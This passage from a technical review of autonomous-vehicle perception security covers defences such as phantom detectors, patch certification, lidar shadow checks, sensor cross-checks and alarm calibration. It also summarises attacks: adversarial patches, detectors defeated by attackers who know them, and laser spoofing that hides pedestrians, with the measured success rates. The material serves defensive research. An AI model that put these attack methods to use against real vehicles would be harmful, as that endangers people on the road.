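GhostBusters, the check that Nassi and colleagues developed against phantoms, uses four small neural networks, each of which examines one kind of evidence that a detected object is real. The first examines reflected light, since a projector or screen lights an object differently from the sun or headlights. The second examines context, since a stop sign in the middle of an advertisement is suspicious. The third examines the surface, where brickwork or asphalt may show through a projection. The fourth examines depth, which a moving car can estimate from a single camera because nearby objects shift more between frames than distant ones. A final step combines the four results into one decision.

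Any one of these clues can mislead, since real road signs are flat and a real pedestrian may stand in a strange place. It is much harder to make a projection that looks real on all four, which is why the networks are separate.

GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms at a threshold that produced no false alarms in the test. But if a test contained 3,000 real objects and the monitor flagged none of them, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence). A car passes thousands of signs, vehicles and pedestrians in a few days, so that rate could produce a few false alarms in that time. Electronic speed limit signs on motorways may be a particular problem, because they give off light as a billboard does, and a false alarm could make the car ignore a legal limit.

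*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* proposes a similar check for misleading text, which compares the text with the visible surroundings. In one case, a drone has to find a safe rooftop, and a sign reading "Safe to land" lies on a roof with people on it. The defence detects the people, classifies the sign as misleading and picks another roof. The same check would probably have rejected the left turn in *CHAI*, since the pedestrians were in view. It helps less when nothing visible contradicts the false text, as with a fake diversion sign on an empty road. A remote human looking at the same image might be fooled too.

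### Does the answer survive masking?

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, try to remove the patch without knowing where it is. Their method covers part of the image with a blank square, runs the classifier, then moves the square and repeats. The square's positions overlap enough that at least one must cover the whole patch, wherever it is.

The size of the squares follows from the size of the patch. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide, and k positions along each side, the step s between positions and the width m of the mask are:

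s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

Xiang and colleagues use images 224 pixels wide and six mask positions along each side, which gives 36 masks. A patch that covers 2% of the pixels is about 32 pixels wide, so s = 33 and m = 64. Each mask hides about 8% of the image.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier label it "speed limit". Most of the 36 masked images still show some of the patch and get the same label, but at least one mask covers the patch completely, and that image gets the label "stop". Because the labels disagree, the method runs a second round, keeping the mask that produced "stop" and adding each of the 36 masks to it in turn. The first mask already hides the patch, so all 36 labels should be "stop", and the method returns that label. If the first mask had missed part of the patch and produced "yield", one of the second masks would cover the patch and change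 the label, so the method would discard "yield". If the method discards every minority label, it returns the majority label.

The method comes with a proof. Take a clean image with a known correct label, and suppose the classifier still gives that label under every possible pair of masks. Then no patch within the assumed size can change the method's final answer:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because one mask removes the patch and gives the right one.
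- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and gives the right label.
- The right label can't lose to a wrong majority, because the mask that removes the patch gives the right label in the first round, and every second mask then confirms it.

The attacker may know everything about the classifier and the defence and may put any pattern in the patch. Xiang and colleagues call the share of test images that meet the condition the certified robust accuracy. With their best classifier on ImageNet, the results were:

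| Patch size (share of pixels) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 |

The best earlier method had certified 26.0% at a patch size of 2%. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, PatchCleanser certified 96.4%. The guarantee weakens as patches grow, covering only 20.5% of ImageNet images when the patch is half as wide and half as high as the image. It also weakens when the attacker can vary the patch's proportions or use two patches. In a smaller test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for one square patch of 1%, 49.8% for one rectangular patch of any proportions up to that area, and 45.8% for two square patches of 1% each.

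The guarantee applies only to a test set, because certifying an image requires its correct label, which is not available for a new image on the road. The guarantee also fails if the patch is larger than the developers assumed. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, a patch covering 2% of the image is a sticker less than 11 centimetres across. A poster over the whole sign is far outside the guarantee, because a mask that covered the poster would cover the sign too.

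Road signs may be harder to certify than ordinary photographs. The classifier can recognise a dog with its tail or an ear covered, but a mask over the first digit of a speed limit removes the only difference between 25 and 35, so the image fails the certification condition even without an attack. The method also needs an image to classify, so it does not protect against attacks that stop the object detector from finding the sign.

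Running the classifier this often is slow. The version with 36 masks took 0.67 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres, and a street scene can contain several signs to check. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy at 2% was only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masks in parallel on several processors, or checking only some frames.

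### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of altered images and defeated all of them. Some were separate neural networks, and others used statistical tests or compared the model's answers before and after blurring the image. An attacker who knows the detector can search for a pattern that fools both the classifier and the detector. Five detectors added no protection against such an attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

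A detector's first test can be misleading. One of the detectors caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attackers didn't know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks with the detector in mind, every attempt succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the same type of detector did poorly even against unaware attackers, catching 70% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 40%.

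*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a good enough detector could be turned into a good classifier, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Let d(x, x̂) be the distance between an image x and an altered version x̂. A detector is robust on x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

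Tramèr uses such a detector to construct a classifier that is robust up to ε/2. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image. When x̂ is within ε/2 of x, the search always succeeds, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for that image must be correct.

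The argument has three premises. The detector has to withstand every alteration within ε, including those designed to evade it. The distance has to be a metric, so going from x to x′ via x̂ is never shorter than going directly. The classifier may need an impossible amount of computation for its search, so the result doesn't provide a practical classifier. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. That is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof.

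Tramèr used this result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors, and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One was the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, described earlier as a measure of unfamiliarity. Their reported results on attacks imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at a level of alteration where the best known classifier reached 59%. Most likely, the attacks in the original tests were too weak.

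### How far physical limits protect a car

An attacker with a printer and tape can't change every pixel that reaches the camera. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and usually on a model the attacker has never seen. The low success rate on production cars suggests that these limits matter. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later check from some of the PercepGuard researchers, reports that adaptive attackers need alterations 30 times stronger than in earlier work on object tracking.

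Tramèr's proof doesn't apply to patches, because patch size is not a metric. If one sticker goes on the left edge of a sign and another on the right, each is a small patch, but a single patch covering both would cover most of the sign. That patch is larger than the two small ones combined, whereas the proof requires the distance from the original sign to the sign with both stickers to be no greater than the sum of the distances from each to the sign with one sticker.

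Limited evidence suggests that detecting patches isn't much easier than classifying patched images correctly. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, which only detects patches, using the same masks. Minority Reports could certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, but only with more errors on clean ones. When both methods had about 84% accuracy on clean images, each certified about 60%.

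Laboratory tests often require changes too faint for a human to notice, but a physical attacker can also use a conspicuous patch on an empty road, where nobody is there to see it. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested an adaptive physical attack on camera systems that track a moving target. PercepGuard caught an average of 2.8% of these attacks, less than its usual 5% false alarm rate on harmless objects. The attack did not target a driverless car, but the result suggests that physical limits alone will not protect a check once attackers know about it.

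An attacker may also want only to set off the alarm. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can force a detection-only method to reject every image. A patch that makes the answers for the masked images disagree would be enough. If the car stops or calls a remote human whenever it rejects an image, a sticker can block a street without ever causing a wrong label.

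## False laser echoes and cross-checks between sensors

A car with lidar can often detect that a pedestrian is only a projected image, because the lidar picks up flat road where the camera shows a person. This check depends on an accurate lidar scan, and an attacker at the roadside can use a laser to alter the scan.

### How a false echo adds or hides an object

A lidar fires each pulse in a known direction and computes the distance from the time t until the echo arrives:

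d = c · t / 2

A lidar calculates distance from the time light takes to reach an object and return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds puts a point 30 metres away. Lidars normally keep only the strongest return, so a stronger pulse from another laser can replace the real echo. If the false pulse arrives after 40 nanoseconds, the point moves to 6 metres away but stays on the same line from the sensor, because its direction depends only on where the lidar was aiming.

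To add a fake car, an attacker has to shift many points onto the outline of a car, which requires predicting when the lidar will fire in each direction. Hiding a real car takes less precision, because a flood of false pulses scatters the car's points to random distances and the object detector no longer finds the shape of a car.

### Older and newer lidars

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) studied nine lidars. Earlier researchers had worked almost entirely with one, the Velodyne VLP-16, and had added at most about 200 false points in a chosen shape. The 2023 team added more than 6,000 on the same sensor, while a real car just ahead produces about 2,000. But the VLP-16 was the only lidar on which the team could draw a chosen shape.

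Many newer lidars have two features that manufacturers added to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse is sent, so false echoes appear at the wrong distances. The typical error was 1.5 metres on one sensor and more than 100 metres on another. Pulse fingerprinting gives the pulses a pattern, apparently the gap between two closely spaced pulses, and the sensor rejects most echoes that lack it.

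In simulations with five detector designs, randomisation cut the share of fake cars the detectors accepted from at least 80% to between 16% and 34%. The training data had an even larger effect. One design still accepted every fake after training on the nuScenes dataset, but the version in Baidu's Apollo driving software accepted only 10%. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points. That helps it find real cars that are mostly hidden and makes it hard to fool by removing points, but also causes it to detect a car in scattered false points.

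Randomisation gave much less protection against hiding attacks. Sato and colleagues simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. When the attack began at least 18 metres from the stationary car, the moving car crashed in all ten runs with three of the four lidars tested. With the fourth, which had fingerprinting, it never crashed.

### Attacks on a moving car

Before 2025, nobody had shown this kind of lidar spoofing attack on a target moving faster than 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, describes tests at up to 60 km/h. A human drove a car with a roof lidar along a private road towards a standing pedestrian, while a roadside device tracked the lidar from as far as 110 metres. The team attacked a Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing, and a Hesai AT128, which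 has fingerprinting. The AT128 required a new attack that used some knowledge of its scan timing.

The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, in per cent, counting each successful attack as a miss. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian (m) | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 85 | 50 | 27 | 68 |
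| 10–20 | 85 | 0 | 72 | 50 |
| 20–30 | 96 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 30–40 | 100 | 0 | 87 | 47 |
| 40–50 | 100 | 11 | 100 | 30 |
| 50–60 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| 60–70 | 100 | 24 | 100 | 0 |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop once it starts braking, so the Horizon result is serious. The AT128 result is harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack. The 50% "success rate" at that range is therefore no evidence that the attack had any effect. The attack made a clear difference only at longer distances.

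In a separate test, a vehicle with an older lidar, running the open-source driving system Autoware, hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h and stopped for a false wall at 15 km/h. None of the published tests described here involved a commercial robotaxi, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's cars may have their own countermeasures. Their device needed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

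*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks that use electromagnetic interference instead of light. They hid an object from 5 metres away without precise aiming, and switched off two lidar models. Fingerprinting may not help here, because the interference acts on the sensor's electronics. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses false echoes to attack localisation, the car's estimate of its own position. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, assumes that an attacker needs only publicly available scan patterns. That is realistic for hiding objects, but the patterns would not be enough to fake a convincing car on a lidar with randomised timing.

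### Does the object block light?

A solid object stops the laser, so few points should appear behind it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, built a check called CARLO on this principle. For each detected car, it looks at the cone of beams aimed at the car's box and computes:

g = points behind the box / all points in the cone

Suppose 2,000 beams point at a fake car and the attacker controls 200 of them. The other 1,800 pass through and hit whatever is behind it, so g, the share of beams that pass through, is 0.9. If the car were real, perhaps 100 beams would pass through its windows, and g would be 0.05. Points on the ground make the two cases harder to tell apart, so CARLO sends unclear cases to a slower test. That test divides the box around the car into small cells and measures the share of cells that beams crossed without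 hitting anything, which is large for a fake car. Together, the tests take 8.5 milliseconds per car on average.

CARLO caught about 95% of fake cars placed 5 to 8 metres ahead, and at least 99.5% of the cars it flagged were fake. Every test scene contained a fake car, so the second figure doesn't give the false alarm rate on the road. At that level of precision, CARLO could wrongly flag about one real car in every 200 scans, or one every 20 seconds at ten scans a second. The real cars it wrongly flagged were all at least 40 metres away, where a mistake is less urgent.

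Small objects are harder to check this way, so Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, examine the gap that an object leaves in the scan behind it. For a lidar at height H and an object of height h at distance d, the gap has length:

l = d · h / (H − h)

A child 1 metre tall, standing 8 metres from a lidar mounted 2 metres above the ground, should leave a gap 8 metres long in the laser points behind them. A few stray points can appear in a real gap, so Shadow-Catcher gives more weight to points near the object and near the gap's centre line. It raises an alarm if the weighted average is too high.

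Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. With ten real objects nearby, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 51% if the errors were independent. Most false alarms occurred when a larger object stood behind the one being tested. Shadow-Catcher mostly missed fake objects where the scan was already empty, so there was a gap behind them by chance.

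The number of laser points on an object is another clue, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the object's distance. In the street scans that Hau and colleagues used, cars at 5 to 10 metres had 2,040 points on average. Scaling by the square of the distance gives about 375 points at 15 to 20 metres, close to the measured average of 405. An apparent car with only 200 points at 7 metres is therefore suspicious, though the same count would be normal for a pedestrian at 12 metres, where the average is 207.

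CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both assume that an attacker can add at most 200 points. The 2023 equipment exceeded that limit on the VLP-16, where it could draw a complete car and remove the points behind it. The two checks may still complement fingerprinting, because they were designed to catch sparse fakes. On the fingerprinted lidar in the 2023 study, about 100 false points got through, and detectors still accepted most fake cars with that many points.

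### Comparing camera, lidar and radar

When an attacker hides an object from the lidar, the lidar detector outputs no box to check, so the system needs another sensor to find the object. For example, the camera and radar might detect a pedestrian about 30 metres ahead that the lidar misses.

The software first works out which detections belong to the same object. It converts them to one coordinate system and one moment, since a car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second. It can then compare two distance estimates a and b, with typical errors σ_a and σ_b, by computing:

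(a − b)² / (σ_a² + σ_b²)

If the camera puts the pedestrian at 33 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, and the radar puts them at 30.5 metres with a typical error of 0.5 metres, the squared gap divided by the sum of the squared errors is 6.25/9.25 = 0.68. With a limit of, say, 9, the two readings match. If both sensors were accurate to 0.1 metres, the same 2.5-metre gap would give about 312, and the readings would not match.

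The next step is to measure how surprising the lidar's miss is. If its detector finds a pedestrian at this distance and in this weather with probability P, a simple disagreement score is −log(1 − P). The score is 3.9 when P is 0.98, but only 0.67 when P is 0.49, the AT128's detection rate at 20 to 30 metres without an attack. Developers therefore need to measure P separately for different distances, weather conditions and types of object.

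When the lidar disagrees with the camera and radar, the software has to decide which sensor to distrust. A majority vote would favour the camera and radar, but Hau and colleagues point out that sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, works as a defence only if most of the sensors are not under attack. A vote also fails when fog affects the camera and lidar together. Direct evidence of a fault is more useful, such as a saturated patch in the camera image or random distances across one part of the laser scan.

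Researchers seem to disagree about how easy those random distances are to recognise. Sato and colleagues expect the pattern to be easy to detect. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) calls the false points statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone, but also describes the result as nearly random noise. Both can be right if each false point looks normal and only the region as a whole looks strange. Recognising the attack still does not recover the hidden pedestrian.

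The last step is to pass the conflict to the planner. A message such as "possible pedestrian at 30 metres, detected by camera and radar, lidar unreliable in this direction" is more useful than one reporting either a confirmed pedestrian or an empty lane. The planner can then at least slow down, a simple precaution suggested by Sato and colleagues.

### Disagreement without an attack

Sensors often give conflicting readings in ordinary traffic. Fog reflects laser light and hides what lies beyond it, while radar waves mostly pass through. Low sun can wash out part of a camera image but affects lidar much less. A shop window can reflect the laser so that a parked car appears to be behind the glass, and metal barriers can create similar false objects on radar. Sensors also have different ranges. In Hau and colleagues' data, a pedestrian 45 to 50 metres away had only 16 laser points on average,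 so a camera may well recognise the person first.

Suppose the camera detector finds a pedestrian in 95% of frames and the lidar detector independently does so in 90%. Exactly one of them then finds the pedestrian in 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of frames. At ten frames a second, a strict check that raises an alarm at every disagreement would average 1.4 alarms a second for one clearly visible pedestrian.

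Requiring the disagreement to last for five frames would almost eliminate these alarms only if the errors were independent, and they usually aren't, because glare or fog that hides a person in one frame will probably do so in the next. The requirement also adds a half-second delay, during which a car at 60 km/h travels more than 8 metres. Developers can relax the check in bad weather, but an attacker could then wait for fog.

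### Attacks designed for several sensors

How well sensor fusion protects a car depends on how the system handles disagreements between sensors. If the planner reacts to an object that any one sensor reports, an attacker can create a phantom by fooling one sensor but has to fool all of them to hide a real object. If the planner reacts only when every sensor reports the object, the reverse is true. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, the attacker has to fool two sensors to do either.

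Many systems don't give their sensors equal weight. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, lists lidar dominating the fusion as one of the conditions for a hidden object to lead to a collision. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that combine two views of the same laser scan. One view dominated the result, and the attack succeeded as often as before.

Sato and colleagues' crash with Autoware shows what happens without a cross-check, because the object detector in that test used only lidar points. They cite the crash as evidence that fusion is "far from being sufficient as a defense", but it doesn't show that a cross-check would fail.

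Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement are better evidence that cross-checks can fail. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton et al., 2022) describes an attack that places false laser points in line with a real car that the camera can see. A single camera measures distance poorly, so its bounding box around the real car appears to confirm a car at the false distance. The attacker doesn't need to know the perception model, but does need to control the position of up to about 200 laser points. In the 2023 measurements, only the VLP-16 lidar allowed that much control. Radar could also expose the error, because it measures distance directly.

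*Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao et al., 2021) describes an attack that uses a solid object, such as a traffic cone, instead of a laser. The attacker computes a shape that makes both the camera and lidar models miss the object, so adding a second sensor doesn't help when the attack succeeds.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| False car in a laser scan | When the lidar fires in each direction | The timing of false echoes |
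| Hiding an object with a flood of pulses | Where the lidar is | A laser that stays on target |
| Hiding an object from the AT128 | Also some of its scan timing | A laser that stays on target |
| False points behind or in front of a real car | Where the camera sees the car, and the lidar's timing | The position of up to about 200 points |
| Solid object that both models miss | How both perception models work | The object's shape and place on the road |

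A solid object with a deceptive shape still blocks the laser, leaving a gap in the scan behind it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) describes a method that searches for these gaps and works back to whatever caused them, even if the object detector found nothing there. This should help against such objects, but it would probably fail against a flood of false pulses, which fills the gap with random points.

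## Setting the alarm threshold

The anomaly scores, language-model monitors and sensor cross-checks described so far all need a cutoff above which the car reacts. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. No cutoff avoids both, because some ordinary scenes score higher than some dangerous ones.

### Base rates and alarms per hour

Suppose a detector's scores for ordinary frames follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for unusual frames follow the same curve centred on 3.29. Its AUROC, the chance that an unusual frame scores higher than an ordinary one, would be 99%, an excellent benchmark result. The table shows how this detector would perform on the road if one frame in 1,000 were unusual and the camera took 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour.

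| Threshold | False alarm rate | Ordinary frames flagged per hour | Unusual frames caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 1,800 | 95% | 1.9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 360 | 83% | 7.7% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 36 | 58% | 37% |
| 4.03 | 0.003% | 1 | 23% | 89% |

To check the first row, take 100,000 frames. The detector flags 95 of the 100 unusual ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms are correct. In general, if π is the share of frames that are unusual, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

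share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Half the alarms are correct when f is about equal to πd. This detector reaches that point at a threshold of about 3.3, where its false alarm rate is about 0.05% and it catches only half of the unusual frames. This problem tends not to show up in benchmarks because they contain so many unusual images. If half the test images were unusual, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct at the first threshold.

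The 1,800 flagged frames would form fewer than 1,800 alarms, since a strange-looking building stays in view for many frames. If the flagged frames came in five-second runs, there would be 36 runs an hour, or one every 100 seconds. That might be tolerable if the car only logged each run, but not if it braked each time.

Adding more monitors can make the problem worse. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the object detector misread 20% of the test images. Three monitors, any of which could reject an image, together caught about half of those errors, but they also rejected another 31% of the test images, which the detector had read correctly. Only about a quarter of the rejections were justified, even though errors were 200 times as common as in the example above. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too large for a safety-critical system.

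### Combining frames over time

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait until at least m of the last n frames score above the threshold. With a 5% false alarm rate per frame and a rule of 3 in 5, the chance that five ordinary frames set off the alarm is:

10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

This would cut the 1,800 flags an hour to about 42 if frames were independent. But at 50 km/h a car moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so a mural that raises the score in one frame will probably raise it in the next twenty. If false alarms always came in long runs, the rule would remove almost none of them. The real figure is between 42 and 1,800, and developers can find it only by testing on continuous recordings.

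A cumulative sum also takes account of how high each score is:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − δ)

Here s_t is the score of frame t, δ is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit τ. With δ = 3 and τ = 10, a single score of 5 among ordinary scores of 2 raises S_t to 2, and it falls back to zero within two frames. If the scores stay at 7, S_t rises to 4, 8 and then 12, which triggers the alarm on the third frame. If they stay at 5, the alarm comes on the sixth frame, whereas an m-of-n rule with a frame threshold of 6 would never raise one.

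Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a cumulative sum and a sliding-window rule on a simulated emergency braking system. The car approached a stopped vehicle about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network trained only on scenes with light rain estimated the distance from camera images. In one run with heavier rain, the network's error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The monitors caught all 92 runs with heavier rain and raised zero to two false alarms in 108 ordinary runs, depending on the settings. If each ordinary run lasted seven seconds, like the one illustrated in the paper, they total less than 13 minutes. Even a monitor with no false alarms in that time could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14 an hour, at 95% confidence.

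The average delay was 12 to 21 frames at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 17 to 29 metres. For one monitor, raising the threshold enough to remove its only false alarm added 3.4 frames, or nearly 5 metres. The distance travelled during the delay adds to the stopping distance, which at 100 km/h grows from 77 to 105 metres if the car waits one second before braking.

### Fitting a threshold to ordinary driving

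Developers have few recordings of unusual scenes but plenty of ordinary driving. They can therefore choose a false alarm rate first and look for the score that ordinary frames exceed that often. An early example is SelfOracle, a monitor that Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built on reconstruction error. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on ordinary images and set the threshold at:

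θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

F(x) is the fitted probability that an ordinary error is at most x, and ε is the chosen false alarm rate. On one dataset, the fitted curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. A 5% false alarm rate sets the threshold at about 0.056, and a 1% false alarm rate sets it at about 0.065. On the road, the software averages the error over recent frames before comparing it with the threshold, so one odd frame does not cause an alarm.

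The test used three driving networks in a simulator at up to 30 mph. Most of the 72 simulations added darkness, rain, snow or fog. To count as a success, an alarm had to come in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the combined results for one of the two best-performing reconstruction networks:

| Chosen false alarm rate | False alarms, ordinary conditions | False alarms, added weather or darkness | Failures predicted | Correct alarms, added weather or darkness |
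|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a 1% false alarm rate in ordinary conditions, but the detailed results give 4.6% for that setting.

The AUROC was 92%, yet fewer than a third of the alarms were correct. About 6% of the time windows in that test led to a failure. If only one window in 1,000 did, just 0.6% of alarms would be correct at the error rates in the first row.

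The gamma curve predicted the false alarm rate well at the 5% setting but less well at 1%, where the actual rate was five times lower than predicted. For a rival detector fitted in the same way, the actual rate was four times higher than predicted. Low rates depend on the far end of the curve, where there is little data to fit, so a developer who wants one false alarm an hour can't safely use such a curve to set the threshold. A monitor with few false alarms can also miss most failures. One version raised no false alarms in ordinary conditions at the 5% setting but predicted only 10% of failures.

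### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration avoids fitting a curve by using only the order of the scores. Engineers take n scores from ordinary driving that they did not use for training and sort them from lowest to highest. For a chosen false alarm rate α, they compute:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The threshold is the k-th lowest score, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new score is higher.

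Suppose the nine held-out scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.6, and the chosen rate is 20%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 2.9. If a new ordinary score comes from the same source as the nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It exceeds 2.9 only if it takes the ninth or tenth place, which has a probability of 2/10. For any n, the same argument gives:

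P(false alarm) ≤ (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α

When α is very small, k can exceed n, and then no held-out score is high enough to serve as the threshold. A 5% false-alarm rate needs at least 19 scores, and a rate of one in 36,000 frames needs at least 35,999. These scores can't all come from the same hour of driving, because neighbouring frames are so similar.

Cai and Koutsoukos convert each new score into a p-value, the share of the n held-out scores that are at least as high, and flag the input if the p-value is below ε. With nine held-out scores, one ordinary input in ten will score above all of them, get a p-value of 0 and cause an alarm however small ε is. Counting the new score itself, so that p = (1 + count)/(n + 1), fixes the problem. This correction matters when n is small, but it makes a negligible difference with the 2,040 calibration images in their braking test.

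The guarantee is an average over possible sets of held-out scores, so the false alarm rate for the set the engineers collected can be higher than the limit. With 999 scores and a 5% limit, the typical deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, but in the nine-score example it is 12. The guarantee also averages over kinds of road, so a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% on motorways and 20% in towns would meet a 5% limit if four-fifths of the frames came from motorways. The guarantee does not limit missed detections, so even a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it.

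To limit missed detections, engineers can calibrate on dangerous examples instead. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor calibrated on simulated flights that exceeded a safety limit. In tests with 50 such flights per calibration, the miss rate stayed below its bound. This could work for a known hazard such as heavy rain, but nobody can collect a representative sample of objects a car has never encountered.

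### When the calibration data no longer fits

The conformal argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new scores is equally likely. An unfamiliar object violates this assumption without invalidating the false alarm limit, which covers only ordinary inputs. But ordinary inputs also violate the assumption, because neighbouring frames are alike and conditions change, and this can invalidate the limit.

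Cai and Koutsoukos's way of combining frames can overstate the evidence when successive frames are similar. For each frame they compute a factor ε·p^(ε−1), multiply the factors together, and average the product over all values of ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5 and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.71. For independent ordinary frames the factor averages 1, so a large product is strong evidence of a change. But a mural that gives a p-value of 0.01 in ten successive frames produces a product of about 10 million at ε = 0.5, even though the car has passed only one unusual object. In one of their ordinary runs, a speed limit sign raised the monitor's value until the car had passed it.

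The product would keep growing in ordinary driving, so Cai and Koutsoukos compute it only over a short window of successive frames. They argue that frames within the window differ mainly by random noise and are therefore exchangeable. That may be true among the frames in the window, but not between them and the calibration frames, which come from many different scenes. The alarm limit therefore has to come from trial runs, which is how they chose it.

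A better solution is to treat a whole journey as one observation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that smooths the scores in each run and keeps only the highest. If a car developer did this for 99 ordinary journeys with α = 5%, the threshold would be the 95th lowest of the 99 maximum scores, and at most 5% of new journeys should contain a false alarm. This works however similar neighbouring frames are, but the journeys must still be exchangeable. According to the paper, changes in the environment, worn hardware and drifting sensors can all break the guarantee.

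The effect of changing conditions can be large. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated the confidence that an object detector needs before it reports an object. For a limit α on the share of objects missed, they chose the highest cutoff τ that satisfies:

(n/(n + 1)) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per image across the n calibration images. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the new image. With 99 images and a 20% limit, R(τ) can be at most 19.2%.

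On BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, a cutoff calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating for night brought misses back within 20%, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 false objects per image, too many for any planner to use. Between 11% and 18% of objects produced no usable detection at any cutoff, so changing it could not recover them. Separate cutoffs for different conditions also require the car to detect which conditions it is in, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

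### Methods with weaker assumptions

Several methods try to keep a guarantee when conditions change. One of them, robust conformal prediction, assumes that new data differs from the calibration data by no more than a set amount, which the developer has to choose without knowing how different the next winter or city will be. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, compared it with ordinary conformal prediction for predicting collisions in two driving simulations. The robust version had a lower average detection rate in all five settings of their main comparison, although results varied a lot between trials.

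Another approach gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current conditions. Its error bound includes a term for the remaining difference between the calibration and current distributions. This difference is unknown in practice, as Taylor and colleagues point out, so the weights are educated guesses.

Lin and colleagues prefer adaptive conformal prediction, which needs no assumption about the data because it corrects itself after each mistake. Their monitor predicts how close the car will come to an obstacle over the next five time steps, subtracts a safety margin, and raises an alarm if the result is too small. After each prediction it updates:

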